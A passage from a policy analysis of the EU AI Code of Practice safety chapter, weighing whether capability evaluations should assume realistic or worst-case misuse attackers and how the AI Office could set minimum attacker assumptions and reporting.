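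The newer approach can cover far more of the ways a model might improve, but outsiders can no longer tell from a single number whether a developer has followed it. Developers could have kept a fixed minimum and used judgement to decide when to go above it. For example, a company might always assume that outsiders will raise its scores by a factor of at least 1.5, and use a larger factor when its own record is worse.

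### Realistic or worst-case attackers?

The chapter's wording supports two views of how capable an attacker to assume. The reference to "relevant" misuse actors suggests attackers who plausibly exist, as does the glossary's description of elicitation as measuring capabilities "that can likely be attained". But the demand for state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation suggests something closer to the worst case. The introductory principles don't resolve the question, since one calls for effort in proportion to the risk and another for precaution where the science is incomplete.

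The main argument for assuming realistic attackers is that the worst case has no obvious limit. Whatever budget the evaluator assumes, some state could spend ten times as much, so a developer who had to cover every possible attacker could never finish testing. The strongest attackers may also gain the least from a model, because their own experts could do much of the work. If every capable model counts as unacceptable in the worst case, the tiers no longer help decide which models need the most protection.

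An evaluation based on a realistic attacker may miss the most harmful ones, because "realistic" tends to mean common and the most harmful attackers are likely to be rare. Suppose 10,000 amateurs each have a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack with a model's help, and ten skilled groups each have a 1% chance. The expected number of attacks is 0.01 from the amateurs and 0.1 from the skilled groups. An evaluation that covered only the amateurs would miss about 90% of the risk, even though they make up 99.9% of the attackers. The chapter's list of features that can make a risk systemic includes the potential for a small number of actors to cause disproportionate harm.

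What attackers can realistically do also changes over time. They can copy a scaffold on the day someone publishes it, and the weights of an open model stay available for years. GAO saw another problem in the nuclear rules, where the assumed attacker came to resemble the one that industry found feasible to defend against. A developer that chooses its own realistic attacker has a similar incentive to pick one it can defend against.

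The case for realism seems stronger when estimating risk than when testing the model. The chapter separates the two, since Measure 3.4 has developers estimate the probability and severity of harm after evaluating what the model can do. A developer can therefore test with the best elicitation it can manage and account for the rarity of skilled attackers afterwards. If it leaves skilled attackers out of the tests because they are rare, and then lowers its risk estimate for the same reason, it counts their rarity twice. Testing with the best elicitation still requires a budget limit, but the limit would at least be explicit.

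### Who could fill the gaps

The AI Office can issue guidance on the Code's terms and must review the Code at least every two years. It could describe a minimum misuse actor the way the chapter already describes thieves, by number of people, skill, time and money. It could also require developers to report scores at several budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues do, so it can compare models even when companies assume different attackers.

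*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules using definitions that companies partly set for themselves. It proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without requiring companies to make those choices in a particular way. Outsiders could then see whether a developer based its worst-case ceiling on a novice with a chatbot or a team with a million euros, though the developer would still be free to choose the novice.
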